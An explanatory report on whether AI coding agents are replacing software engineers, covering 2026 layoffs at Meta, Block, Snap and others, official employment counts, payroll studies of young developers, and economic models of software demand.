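The team spent most of its effort checking the agents' work. It counted changes that built correctly, passed their tests and survived review, rather than lines of code. An agent's work had to pass automatic tests and visual checks before an engineer saw it, and the agent attached the test results and a recording of the checks. Other agents tapped through the live app as a user would and reported anything that had stopped working. Guo and colleagues write that how much work they could safely hand over to agents depended on how much they trusted these checks.

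People also had to write much more precise instructions. An engineer who reads "remind guests an hour before the meeting" will probably guess what to do about a guest in another time zone, but an agent may get this wrong or fail. The Forum team had to break the work down and settle such questions beforehand, so planning presumably took up some of the time it saved on coding.

Forum is good evidence that a small team can build and release a real app with agents, but a new app is close to the best case for agents. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, AI helped much less in older codebases than in recent ones. Forum's engineers could design the code for agents from the start, which isn't possible for Instagram. Meta also had an obvious interest in publicising a success seven weeks after the Reuters investigation.

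### Cuts at Block, Snap and Intuit

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines three other layoffs that made headlines as examples of AI replacing people. The table lists them alongside Meta's.

| Firm | Jobs cut in 2026 | Reason the company gave | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | About 4,000, February | AI allows "smaller and flatter teams" | Financial pressure after headcount more than tripled in the pandemic |
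| Snap | About 1,000, April | Mainly AI | Losses every full year since 2017, and an investor demanding cuts |
| Intuit | About 3,000, May | Too many managers and coordinators, not AI | New deals with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | About 8,000, May | Lower costs, new team structures and more people on AI | Record revenue, and at least $130 billion of spending on AI infrastructure |

The most dramatic case is Block, which makes the payment apps Square and Cash App and laid off about 40% of its staff. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, pointed to the improvement in AI models in late 2025. But Block's staff had at least tripled during the pandemic, so even after the layoffs it was at least 1.8 times its earlier size. A company that had hired too many people might have made much the same cut without AI.

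Some of Block's employees also disputed Dorsey's account of what AI could do. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on Cash App, wrote that the company had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" and that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". She left after refusing a 75% raise to stay, so she had little to gain from criticising the company. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that Dorsey was sincere but mistaken. They cite Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who argues that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but don't see the 90% of the work that turns it into a finished product.

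Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that AI was generating 65% of the company's new code. Like Google's figures, that percentage doesn't measure how much of an engineer's job AI was doing. The jobs Snap cut are better evidence. About 150 of them were in various roles in a single division, augmented reality, whereas Snap would presumably have cut programmers across the company if agents had made them redundant. The cuts look more like an attempt to scale back an expensive project, particularly as Snap's shares had fallen by more than 30% that year and an activist investor had just published a plan for cutting costs.

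When Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced its layoffs alongside its deals with the two AI labs, several outlets described the cuts as a restructuring around AI. The chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI". Chief executives can have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, and also to deny it, since customers and staff may dislike the idea. But the jobs he said he was cutting were mostly in management and coordination, which fits his explanation.

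Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern in every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they examined. But they are arguing that better AI won't cause mass layoffs even in software, and they tend to treat a financial motive as proof that AI wasn't involved. Both can play a part, since investors may force Snap to cut costs while agents determine how many engineers it can do without. To tell whether agents replaced engineers at Block and Snap, we would need to know whether the companies kept up their output with fewer engineers and whether they later hired people back.

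### Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce

The larger firms have also given mixed explanations. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. But after the October announcement, he told analysts that those cuts weren't really driven by money or AI, at least for now, and that Amazon had built up too many layers as it grew. Engineers still accounted for nearly 40% of the more than 4,700 jobs listed in notices Amazon filed in four states, which suggests that the cuts weren't aimed only at managers.

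Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in May and July 2025, and software engineers were the largest group in its first layoff notice in Washington, its home state. In July, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff that total headcount was almost unchanged because Microsoft had also been hiring. The layoffs therefore don't show that the company as a whole could operate with fewer people.

Google made its biggest cut of recent years, about 12,000 jobs, in January 2023, before coding agents were in use. Salesforce is a clearer example of replacement, although not of engineers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. A mid-level engineer's job is broader than answering routine support questions, and a faulty software release can affect every customer rather than just one.

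### Cutting staff to pay for AI

A firm can also lay off engineers to help pay for AI chips and data centres. This isn't replacement, because it would happen even if the firm's AI agents could do none of the engineers' work.

Meta is the most likely example. Wheatley reports that in April, the month before the layoffs, Meta raised its forecast of capital spending for 2026 by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. According to Politis, analysts expected Meta's AI spending to use up all the cash its business generated that year. Meta listed cutting costs among the aims of Project OT.

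The layoffs could cover only a small part of the bill. If an average employee costs Meta $400,000 a year, cutting 8,000 would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2.5% of $130 billion. That would still matter to a company short of cash. Meta also planned to spend some of the savings on people. TechSpot reports that the company created a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent" and meant to offer large pay packages to top AI engineers.

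Orosz doubts that Meta needed the money, since it made a profit of $68 billion on revenue of $228 billion. He thinks Zuckerberg is more afraid that a small, fast company will do to Meta what Facebook once did to Myspace. But a firm can report a record profit while it runs short of cash, because it pays for its chips when it buys them and spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Both motives could have been at work, and neither requires that an agent had taken over any engineer's tasks.

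### How common is AI washing?

AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when they were made for other reasons. Firms have an incentive to do this because "we are ahead in AI" sounds better than "we hired too many people". In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is viewed more favourably than financial problems. Managers can emphasise AI even when it did play a role, so the true rate of AI washing is probably lower than 59%.

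In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world reported in *Harvard Business Review*, 21% said they had made large cuts to their workforce in anticipation of AI, and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use. An analyst at the research firm Forrester says he asks companies preparing layoffs that they attribute to AI whether they have a tested AI application ready to do the work, and nine times out of ten they don't.

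Much of the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor present as evidence of AI washing may instead show that executives overestimate agents. An executive who cuts staff because he expects agents to do their work next year is telling the truth when he blames AI. If he is wrong about the agents, the remaining staff will have to do more or the company will have to hire again. Project OT seems to have been a plan of this kind. Its planners appear to have believed in it, and they prepared the cuts before they knew whether the technology would be good enough.

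Layoff notices filed in New York show almost no sign of replacement. The state requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it became the first in the US to add a checkbox for whether AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026 only one had, the coffee company Nespresso, whose notice covered 46 workers, about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 who had lost their jobs.

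That is hard to reconcile with what chief executives have been telling the press. If AI were behind a large share of layoffs, more than one company in New York should have reported it. But firms may under-report, because ticking the box could bring bad publicity or help a former employee's lawsuit. Twenty-six Meta employees have already sued the company, claiming that its AI systems picked out workers on medical leave for the May layoffs. Meta says that people made its decisions on ratings and promotions. The question on the form is also hard to answer when AI is one of several causes, and a company that is unsure has good reason to leave the box empty.

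A bigger limitation is that the notices cover only people who lose a job. Firing engineers is an expensive way to benefit from AI, because the company pays severance, damages morale, and loses people who know its systems and could have directed the agents. It is cheaper to leave a job empty when somebody resigns. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research suggesting that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring. Project OT included closing open positions as well as layoffs, and Meta doesn't have to file a notice when it decides not to advertise for a mid-level engineer.

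## Has employment of software engineers fallen?

The number of software engineers in the United States has not fallen, but it has grown much more slowly since late 2022, and employment of the youngest developers has dropped sharply. If firms are replacing engineers mainly by hiring fewer of them, slow growth may be the clearest sign. None of the available data isolates mid-level engineers, but judging by age, they have probably fared much better than beginners and a little worse than senior engineers.

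### The official counts

US employers had 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The bureau counts "computer programmers" separately, and found 92,230 of them. Officially, developers design software and programmers write the code, but many developers do both. A headline about disappearing programmers may therefore refer to a category about one eighteenth the size of the developer category.

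The bureau's August 2026 job profile, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, gives a slightly higher total of 1,717,800 for 2025, probably because it includes self-employed people. That is 1.4% more than the equivalent 2024 figure of 1,693,800 in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which draws on the bureau's projections. The computer scientist Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that the country had more developers as a share of its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly.

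The official count is slow to reflect changes in employment. The May 2025 figure combines six surveys, the earliest from November 2022, so a sudden drop in early 2025 would barely have affected it. The figure also predates the 2026 layoffs and the agents that can finish a day's work unaided.

The bureau has lowered its projection for growth in developer jobs from 16% between 2024 and 2034 to 10% between 2025 and 2035. The new figure is still more than three times the 3% it expects for all occupations. One reason it gives is that companies will need developers to build AI products.

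We can't tell from total employment alone whether firms have replaced engineers with AI, because we would also need to estimate how many engineers they would have employed without it.

### Crane and Soto's estimate of the missing coders

Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made such an estimate in *AI and Coder Employment*. They began by deciding who counts as a coder. O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the Department of Labor, rates how important computer programming is to most jobs on a scale from 1 to 5. They set the cutoff at 2.76, which left ten occupations that employ about 3.7% of US workers, or nearly six million people.

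Software developers are the largest of the ten occupations but make up only a little over a third of the group. The others include web developers, database administrators and some physicists. O*NET has no programming score for software developers, and an estimate based on its description of their tasks was 2.28, below the cutoff. Crane and Soto gave them a 4 instead, because developers often mention writing code when they describe their jobs in census surveys.

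They then compared the growth of coder employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of monthly employment and let its slope change at that date:

*ln(coders) = a + b × t + P × (d + c × t)*

Here *t* is time, and *P* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. The growth rate is *b* before ChatGPT and changes by *c* afterwards. The term *d* allows for a one-off jump in the level.

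| Where the coders work | Growth per year before ChatGPT | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Coder employment kept growing, but at about a fifth of its earlier pace, and it stopped growing in the industries that rely on coders most. The slowdown could have a cause other than AI. About a third of coders work in computer systems design, which consists largely of contractors who build software for other companies. If those companies cut their budgets, the contractors would need fewer coders, but also fewer accountants and sales staff. But an AI that writes code should affect coders more than their colleagues.

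Crane and Soto used this difference to construct a counterfactual. They asked how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had simply kept pace with everyone else in their industries:

*predicted growth = sum over all industries of (share of coders who work in the industry × growth of its other jobs)*

Suppose 40% of coders work in an industry that is growing by 5% and 60% work in one that is growing by 1%. If coder employment in each industry grew as fast as the industry, total coder employment would grow by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6%. If it actually grew by 0.6%, industry growth can't explain the gap of two percentage points, so something affected coders in particular.

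Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already growing about one percentage point a year more slowly than this prediction. After ChatGPT, the annual shortfall was about 3.2 points larger. As a check, Crane and Soto repeated the comparison for the 20% of jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent change.

Over three years, a shortfall of 3% a year adds up to about half a million jobs (5.8 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 0.5 million). Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders presumably found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding. AI may also have raised productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere, which their method can't detect.

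The result also depends on who counts as a coder. Making the group about a quarter larger or smaller left most estimates negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out software developers made little difference, so the result doesn't depend much on the decision to override their score. But this also means that the slowdown isn't specific to developers, let alone to mid-level ones.

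The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that AI had already taken over coders' work. The gap widened significantly only in the middle of 2024. A formal test for breaks in the trend put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, though Crane and Soto suspect that the test conflated the end of the pandemic with the arrival of ChatGPT. Both dates are too early for agents that could do an engineer's tasks, since even in March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour.

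Firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to reduce their need for coders. Hiring and firing are both expensive, so a company that expects to need fewer coders in two years may leave its vacancies unfilled now. Crane and Soto say their data can't distinguish this from hiring that slowed because AI had already made coders more productive. If anticipation explains much of the gap, it could partly close wherever the agents perform worse than firms expected.

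### Young developers have lost the most ground

The clearest decline is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks current AI can do or speed up.

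Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown as fast as in the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.19). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap is still widening. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and across all ages employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

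Researchers disagree about how to measure exposure, but the choice of measure matters little for engineers. Crane and Soto compared two popular measures and found that they differed about half the time on which occupations belonged in the top fifth. Under each measure, more than 98% of coders were in that group.

Software developers follow the general pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses the same payroll data and was last updated in October 2026, reports large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites another Stanford publication, the AI Index, as finding that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from 2024.

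Employment of young workers fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed those they had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, and that this drop was no smaller in occupations highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. The small number of AI-related layoff notices in New York fits this explanation. So does a study of résumés and job postings by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), which found that fewer people were entering junior roles.

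Some other researchers have compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, which seems a more direct test than comparing occupations. But firms don't adopt AI at random. A company under pressure to cut costs might buy AI tools and stop recruiting graduates at the same time, and the tools would appear to have caused the fall in hiring. A firm that hasn't yet adopted AI may also hire less because it expects to adopt it, which would hide part of the effect.

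The payroll data may also exaggerate the national gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average American firm, and their staff are more exposed to AI. In the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, this gap was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources showed similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. Most developers outside manufacturing work in these industries, so the payroll figures are probably a better guide to developers than to young workers in general.

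### Could something other than AI explain it?

Both studies test for other things that happened to the software industry in 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues were studying exposed occupations in general, and some of their tests reveal little about engineers. For instance, when they left out every computer occupation, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths was 19.0 points, almost the same as the 19.3 points with those occupations included. This shows that a slump in technology hiring didn't cause the wider pattern, but not what caused the decline among young developers, because the test removes them from the data.

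**Interest rates.** US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates hurt companies that spend heavily now in the hope of profits later, as many software firms do. Crane and Soto's counterfactual removes any effect that hits everyone in an industry equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap for young workers barely moved, from 17.9 points to 17.8 in their main sample. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it is a weak test for software. The better evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

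Employment in industries with many coders grew by 4.7% a year during the pandemic and then shrank by 1% a year. Crane and Soto calculate that this left employment about where it would have been if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The slump therefore looks like a correction that can be explained without AI.

Even with that slump removed, their counterfactual shows that coders fell behind their colleagues. However, their data can't rule out that firms had overhired coders but not, say, accountants, in which case the correction would look just like an effect of AI. The timing counts against this explanation, since a correction of the pandemic boom should have been fading by mid-2024, when the gap began to widen.

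Payroll data supports a similar argument about young workers. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, losing the earlier gain by late 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

From 2022, US firms had to deduct research and development costs over several years instead of immediately. These costs usually include developers' salaries, so the tax change made developers more expensive to employ, but not most of their colleagues. Comparing developers with other workers in their industry therefore doesn't remove the effect of the change.

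Crane and Soto reply that the slowdown was almost as large in industries with few coders (3.0 points), where the rule should matter less. This supports their argument, but a bank that builds its own software may also count its developers' pay as research. Crane and Soto also cite two studies of the tax change that reach different conclusions about whether it reduced firms' own research spending.

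**Offshoring** is the explanation that the studies exclude least well. A company that moves its programming abroad and keeps its American sales staff ends up with a smaller share of coders in its American workforce, just as it would if AI had replaced them. The same problem appears when Crane and Soto apply their method to older technologies. In one example, they find a sharp loss of data-entry jobs from the 1990s onwards, which they think may reflect the internet and offshoring.

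Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers also weakened in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Firms can't easily move those jobs abroad, so offshoring can't fully explain the pattern across exposed occupations. But software is among the easiest kinds of work to send overseas, and neither study tests whether developers' jobs were moved there.

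When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers fell from about 18 points to 9. In their other sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjusted figures are closer to AI's effect if young workers left college less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for developers, because software development is a graduate occupation.

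No single one of these explanations fits all the evidence well, and AI probably accounts for some of the slowdown. The two datasets roughly agree on when it began. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline for exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, and other causes were probably behind the earlier losses. Crane and Soto's gap also opened up in 2024. But neither team claims to have measured how much of the decline AI caused, and for developers it could be anywhere from a modest share to most of it.

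### Are mid-level engineers losing jobs?

No public dataset counts mid-level engineers, so researchers use age as a rough substitute for seniority. Design Gurus estimates that Meta's mid-level engineers have about two to five years of experience, so one who graduated at 22 would be 24 to 27, which spans the two youngest age groups in the payroll data. Engineers at other firms often stay at this level longer, and some enter the profession late. Ages 26 to 40 should include most mid-level engineers, but also many senior engineers and managers.

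The table shows how employment in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations changed from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with the least exposed fifth. The two columns are for firms that ADP's records cover continuously from 2018 and from 2021.

| Age | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −7.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
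| 35–40 | +0.1 | −3.2 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −1.7 |

None of the differences above age 30 is statistically significant. The difference for ages 26 to 30 is significant only in the second column, where it shrinks to 1.4 points after the adjustment for education. So there may be a small decline among people in their late twenties, about a quarter to two fifths as large as the decline among beginners.

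Another result makes that small decline look more like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people in each occupation hand whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to hand tasks over. For 26- to 30-year-olds it was about 4% lower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The link weakened further with age.

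These figures cover accountants and customer-service staff as well as developers. For developers alone, the dashboard's "modest declines" in the age groups just above 25 support the same conclusion. But employment totals by age don't show changes in seniority. If a firm has 100 mid-level and 100 senior engineers in their early thirties, then cuts the mid-level group to 85 and raises the senior group to 115, the total stays the same.

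Job advertisements usually state the level of the post, so they should be more informative. Tech Times UK reports figures from the job site Indeed showing that US listings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and October 2026, while overall listings fell by 7%. Developer listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

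That leaves 29% for junior and mid-level roles together, and the article doesn't give separate figures for them. The 71% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of listings was already for senior roles. If that share was 65%, the mix hardly changed, but if it was 40%, employers shifted strongly towards experienced people. Either way, employers were adding some jobs below senior level.

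Demand for new engineers seems weaker at technology companies than among employers in general. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the peak of 239,000 in 2022.

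Hiring fell by more than half, but most of these hires probably filled jobs that somebody else had left. When fewer engineers change jobs, firms hire fewer replacements and employ just as many people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures had fallen across all ages since 2022, so lower turnover probably explains part of the drop. The drop is bad for engineers who are looking for work, but it is much weaker evidence about how those who already have jobs are faring.

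The gap between openings and hires is also hard to interpret. Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to find. Employers may also be posting more jobs they aren't serious about filling. Other researchers have found that AI tools encourage this by making advertisements easy to write. Rachitsky's figures don't separate engineers by seniority, so they can't show whether firms are failing to find senior engineers while turning mid-level ones away.

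Some people in the industry think mid-level engineers are most at risk. Willison (2026) quotes findings from a retreat on the future of software engineering, written up by the consultancy Thoughtworks. According to the findings, junior developers are more profitable than ever because AI gets them through the early period when they are a net loss to their team. "The real concern" was mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. They make up most of the industry, and no organisation at the retreat had worked out how to retrain them.

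The argument about skills is plausible. In the boom years, an engineer could build a career on turning clear requests into working code, which is the part of the job that agents now do best. An engineer who can't tell why an agent's fix for the late reminders will fail in the autumn adds little by approving it. But the participants at the retreat spoke anonymously and offered opinions rather than measurements.

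The retreat participants' view that junior developers have become such good value is also hard to reconcile with the payroll data, because firms are hiring fewer of them. Employers may be making a mistake, as Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services argued when he defended junior engineers. Or the participants may have been thinking of the juniors they already employed, who had made it through a much harder selection.

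The two kinds of evidence conflict less over mid-level engineers, because the retreat concerned who will struggle to adapt, while the payroll data covers who has a job now. Dismissing a mid-level engineer also costs a firm far more than not hiring a beginner, so mid-level employment would probably fall later even if agents were equally good at both jobs. The decline so far among people in their late twenties is small and may not be due to AI, and the data cannot show how many of them were mid-level engineers.

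## Would better agents mean fewer engineers?

Better agents could lead firms to employ more engineers or fewer, depending on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper and whether making it still takes human work. So far it does, and the number of US developers has kept growing, though slowly. If agents ever do the whole job, extra demand for software won't create work for engineers, and employment could start falling well before then.

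### When cheaper software creates jobs

Suppose every engineer becomes *g* times as productive. Each piece of software then takes 1/*g* as much labour and, if prices fall in proportion, costs 1/*g* as much. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*. If it is 1.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. Sales grow by a factor of *g^e* while the labour behind each sale shrinks by a factor of *g*, so:

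*employment after ÷ employment before = g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)*

Suppose *g* is 1.5, close to the gain that He and colleagues attributed to AI at the firm with the doubling target. Firms then end up with 22% more engineers if the elasticity is 1.5 (1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22), but 18% fewer if it is 0.5 (1.5^−0.5 ≈ 0.82). Job losses turn into gains when *e* rises above 1, the range in which economists call demand elastic.

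People in the industry often call this the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that when steam engines needed less coal for each task, Britain burned more coal in total. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that total use rises in this way only if demand responds strongly to price.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that customers get the full saving. The price of most software covers servers, sales staff and profit as well as engineers' pay. If pay is half the price and the other half stays the same, a productivity gain of 1.5 cuts the price by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 31%, but employment falls by 12% (1.2^1.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.88). The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep every engineer employed. The simple formula fits better when a firm writes software for itself, because the firm keeps the saving. According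 to Narayanan and Kapoor, most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry.

Above all, the formula assumes that each unit of software still needs some human labour, and that engineers are the people who supply it.

### Bessen's evidence on demand

People who think demand for software is elastic usually point out that developers have become more productive for decades without running out of work. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026), Bessen, an economist at Boston University, calculated that US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. He counted a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. The official employer count is much lower, at 1.7 million, probably because he used a different survey.

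Bessen adds that software output has grown by about 9.3% a year, but doesn't specify the years. If he means 2022 to 2025, the number of developers would have grown by about 3.1% a year (1.093 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.031). But by his own count, it has grown by more than 5% a year since ChatGPT's release. The 9.3% therefore more likely covers the whole period since 2003, in which case it mostly reflects demand before coding agents existed.

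The comparison between output and productivity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bessen defines productivity as output per developer, so output grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers rises. The comparison therefore shows only that firms hired more developers, not that lower prices were the reason. If all the growth since 2003 had been a response to falling prices, and prices had fallen as fast as productivity rose, the elasticity would be about 2.1. The true elasticity is probably lower, since smartphones and online shopping would have increased demand for software even at constant prices.

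Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and Bessen finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI wouldn't create jobs too. One possible reason is speed. At the average pace since 2003, a 50% gain takes almost ten years, which gives customers time to think of new uses and managers time to approve new budgets. Agents might produce the same gain in one or two years. They hadn't nationally by 2025, since three years of growth at 6.0% instead of 3.9% leaves output per developer only about 6% higher than it would otherwise have been. Bessen's data therefore can't show how employers react to a large, sudden gain.

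He doesn't assume that demand will stay elastic forever. In the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a length of cloth. Cloth became so cheap, and people bought so much more of it, that textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts no longer increased sales much. Machines kept improving, and employment fell. Employment in steel and car making followed a similar path.

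Some kinds of software may be closer to that point than others. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps didn't rise as the number of apps grew. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas companies still do many things by hand that software could do. Users also come to expect more from software. A developer who commented on their essay wrote that his company's product search works as well as ever, but colleagues now call it "degraded" because they are used to search engines that match on meaning. Demand for business software is probably still elastic, but this is an inference from its history and from examples like these.

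### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, more distinctively, that software will keep needing people however good the models get. They describe development as a sandwich of three layers. A team decides what to build, executes the plan by designing and writing the software, and delivers it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. The layers overlap in time, so an engineer may move between them all day. In the case of the late calendar reminders, deciding what to build includes choosing what should happen to a 2.30 a.m. meeting on the night the clocks skip that hour, and delivering includes taking responsibility if the repair script damages customers' data.

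On this view, agents have shrunk the middle layer but barely changed the outer two. Those two also require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers, which takes people time to acquire.

The two writers cite a 2019 paper reporting that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. That range is too wide to show how much faster agents could make engineers. Instant coding would make an engineer 1.1 times as fast at the low end and 2.6 times as fast at the high end. They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of logs that open-source developers volunteered to share. Only 44% of the code that agents produced made it into the developers' commits, and commits from barely supervised agents introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-only commits.

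Demirer and colleagues provide firmer support. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, not how customers respond to prices. At 0.25, more AI achieves little without more human effort, whereas above 1, AI could in principle produce software with no human effort. The estimate describes the tools people have used so far, and later ones could be better substitutes.

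Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people would still be needed as models improve. First, once AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use it, so firms gain an edge only from the harder decisions that remain, and people move up to those. Second, people will stay accountable for what they deliver, partly because the law already holds them liable and partly because societies can choose to keep it that way. Future engineers would be like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

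The point about decisions explains why some human judgement will stay valuable, but not why firms would need as many people to exercise it. If agents decide how reminders behave and people decide only which products to build, people will have fewer decisions to make, and senior staff will make most of them. Mid-level engineers don't set their team's direction, so they are more exposed to replacement than the sandwich suggests. The crane comparison is awkward for the same reason, since one operator can lift what once took a gang of labourers. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that jobs will hold up depends on elastic demand as well as a thick sandwich.

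Delivery has also proved easier to automate than they imply. At the firm that doubled its output, AI took over much of the reviewing, and the share of changes that engineers later undid didn't rise.

### The case for full replacement

People who expect agents to replace engineers entirely argue that deciding and delivering are mental work too. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI will eventually take over all the "little islands" of work that people still do better. In a viral post that Bessen quotes, the technology entrepreneur Matt Shumer called AI "a general substitute for cognitive work".

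An agent could in principle read every complaint about the calendar app, build five versions of the reminders, try each on 1% of users and keep the most popular. It could review another agent's code without getting tired. It could also read the entire codebase in minutes, so people would need to understand the code only while they still had to make the decisions. Once agents did all of this better than people, an engineer who insisted on approving each step would slow the work down and sometimes introduce mistakes. Demand for software could then grow a thousandfold without creating any work for engineers, because agents would do the additional work. This would still be a Jevons effect, but it would increase the use of AI rather than the demand for engineers.

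Bessen accepts that software employment could fall if nobody had to work on producing software, but he expects design and verification to require people in the near future.

The elasticity formula can be extended to show what happens on the way there. Let *h* be the fraction of the original human labour that each piece of software still needs, and suppose agents add a cost equal to a tenth of the original price. If prices follow costs, then:

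*employment after ÷ employment before = h × (h + 0.1)^(−e)*

| Human labour still needed per unit of software | Engineers per 100 today, elasticity 1.5 | Engineers per 100 today, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 108 | 65 |
| 20% | 122 | 37 |
| 10% | 112 | 22 |
| 5% | 86 | 13 |
| 1% | 27 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

With elastic demand, employment rises until about a fifth of the human work per sale remains, then falls to zero. It falls because engineers' pay eventually becomes a small part of the cost, so removing more of their work hardly lowers the price. Sales then grow too slowly to make up for the shrinking labour per sale. Cheaper agents delay the peak. If agents added only 1% of the original price, employment would peak when 2% of the human work per sale remained.

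The numbers are only illustrative, since no real market has the same elasticity over such a huge range of prices. But they show that a record number of developers is compatible with full replacement later. If demand is elastic, both sides should expect employment to grow in the early stages.

### How fast, and who answers for mistakes?

In this model, the timing of any fall in employment depends on how quickly agents improve. If the human share of the work halved every year, employment would peak after a little over two years and be below its starting level after four. If the share halved every five years, the same decline would take about twenty years, and many of the affected engineers would have retired by then.

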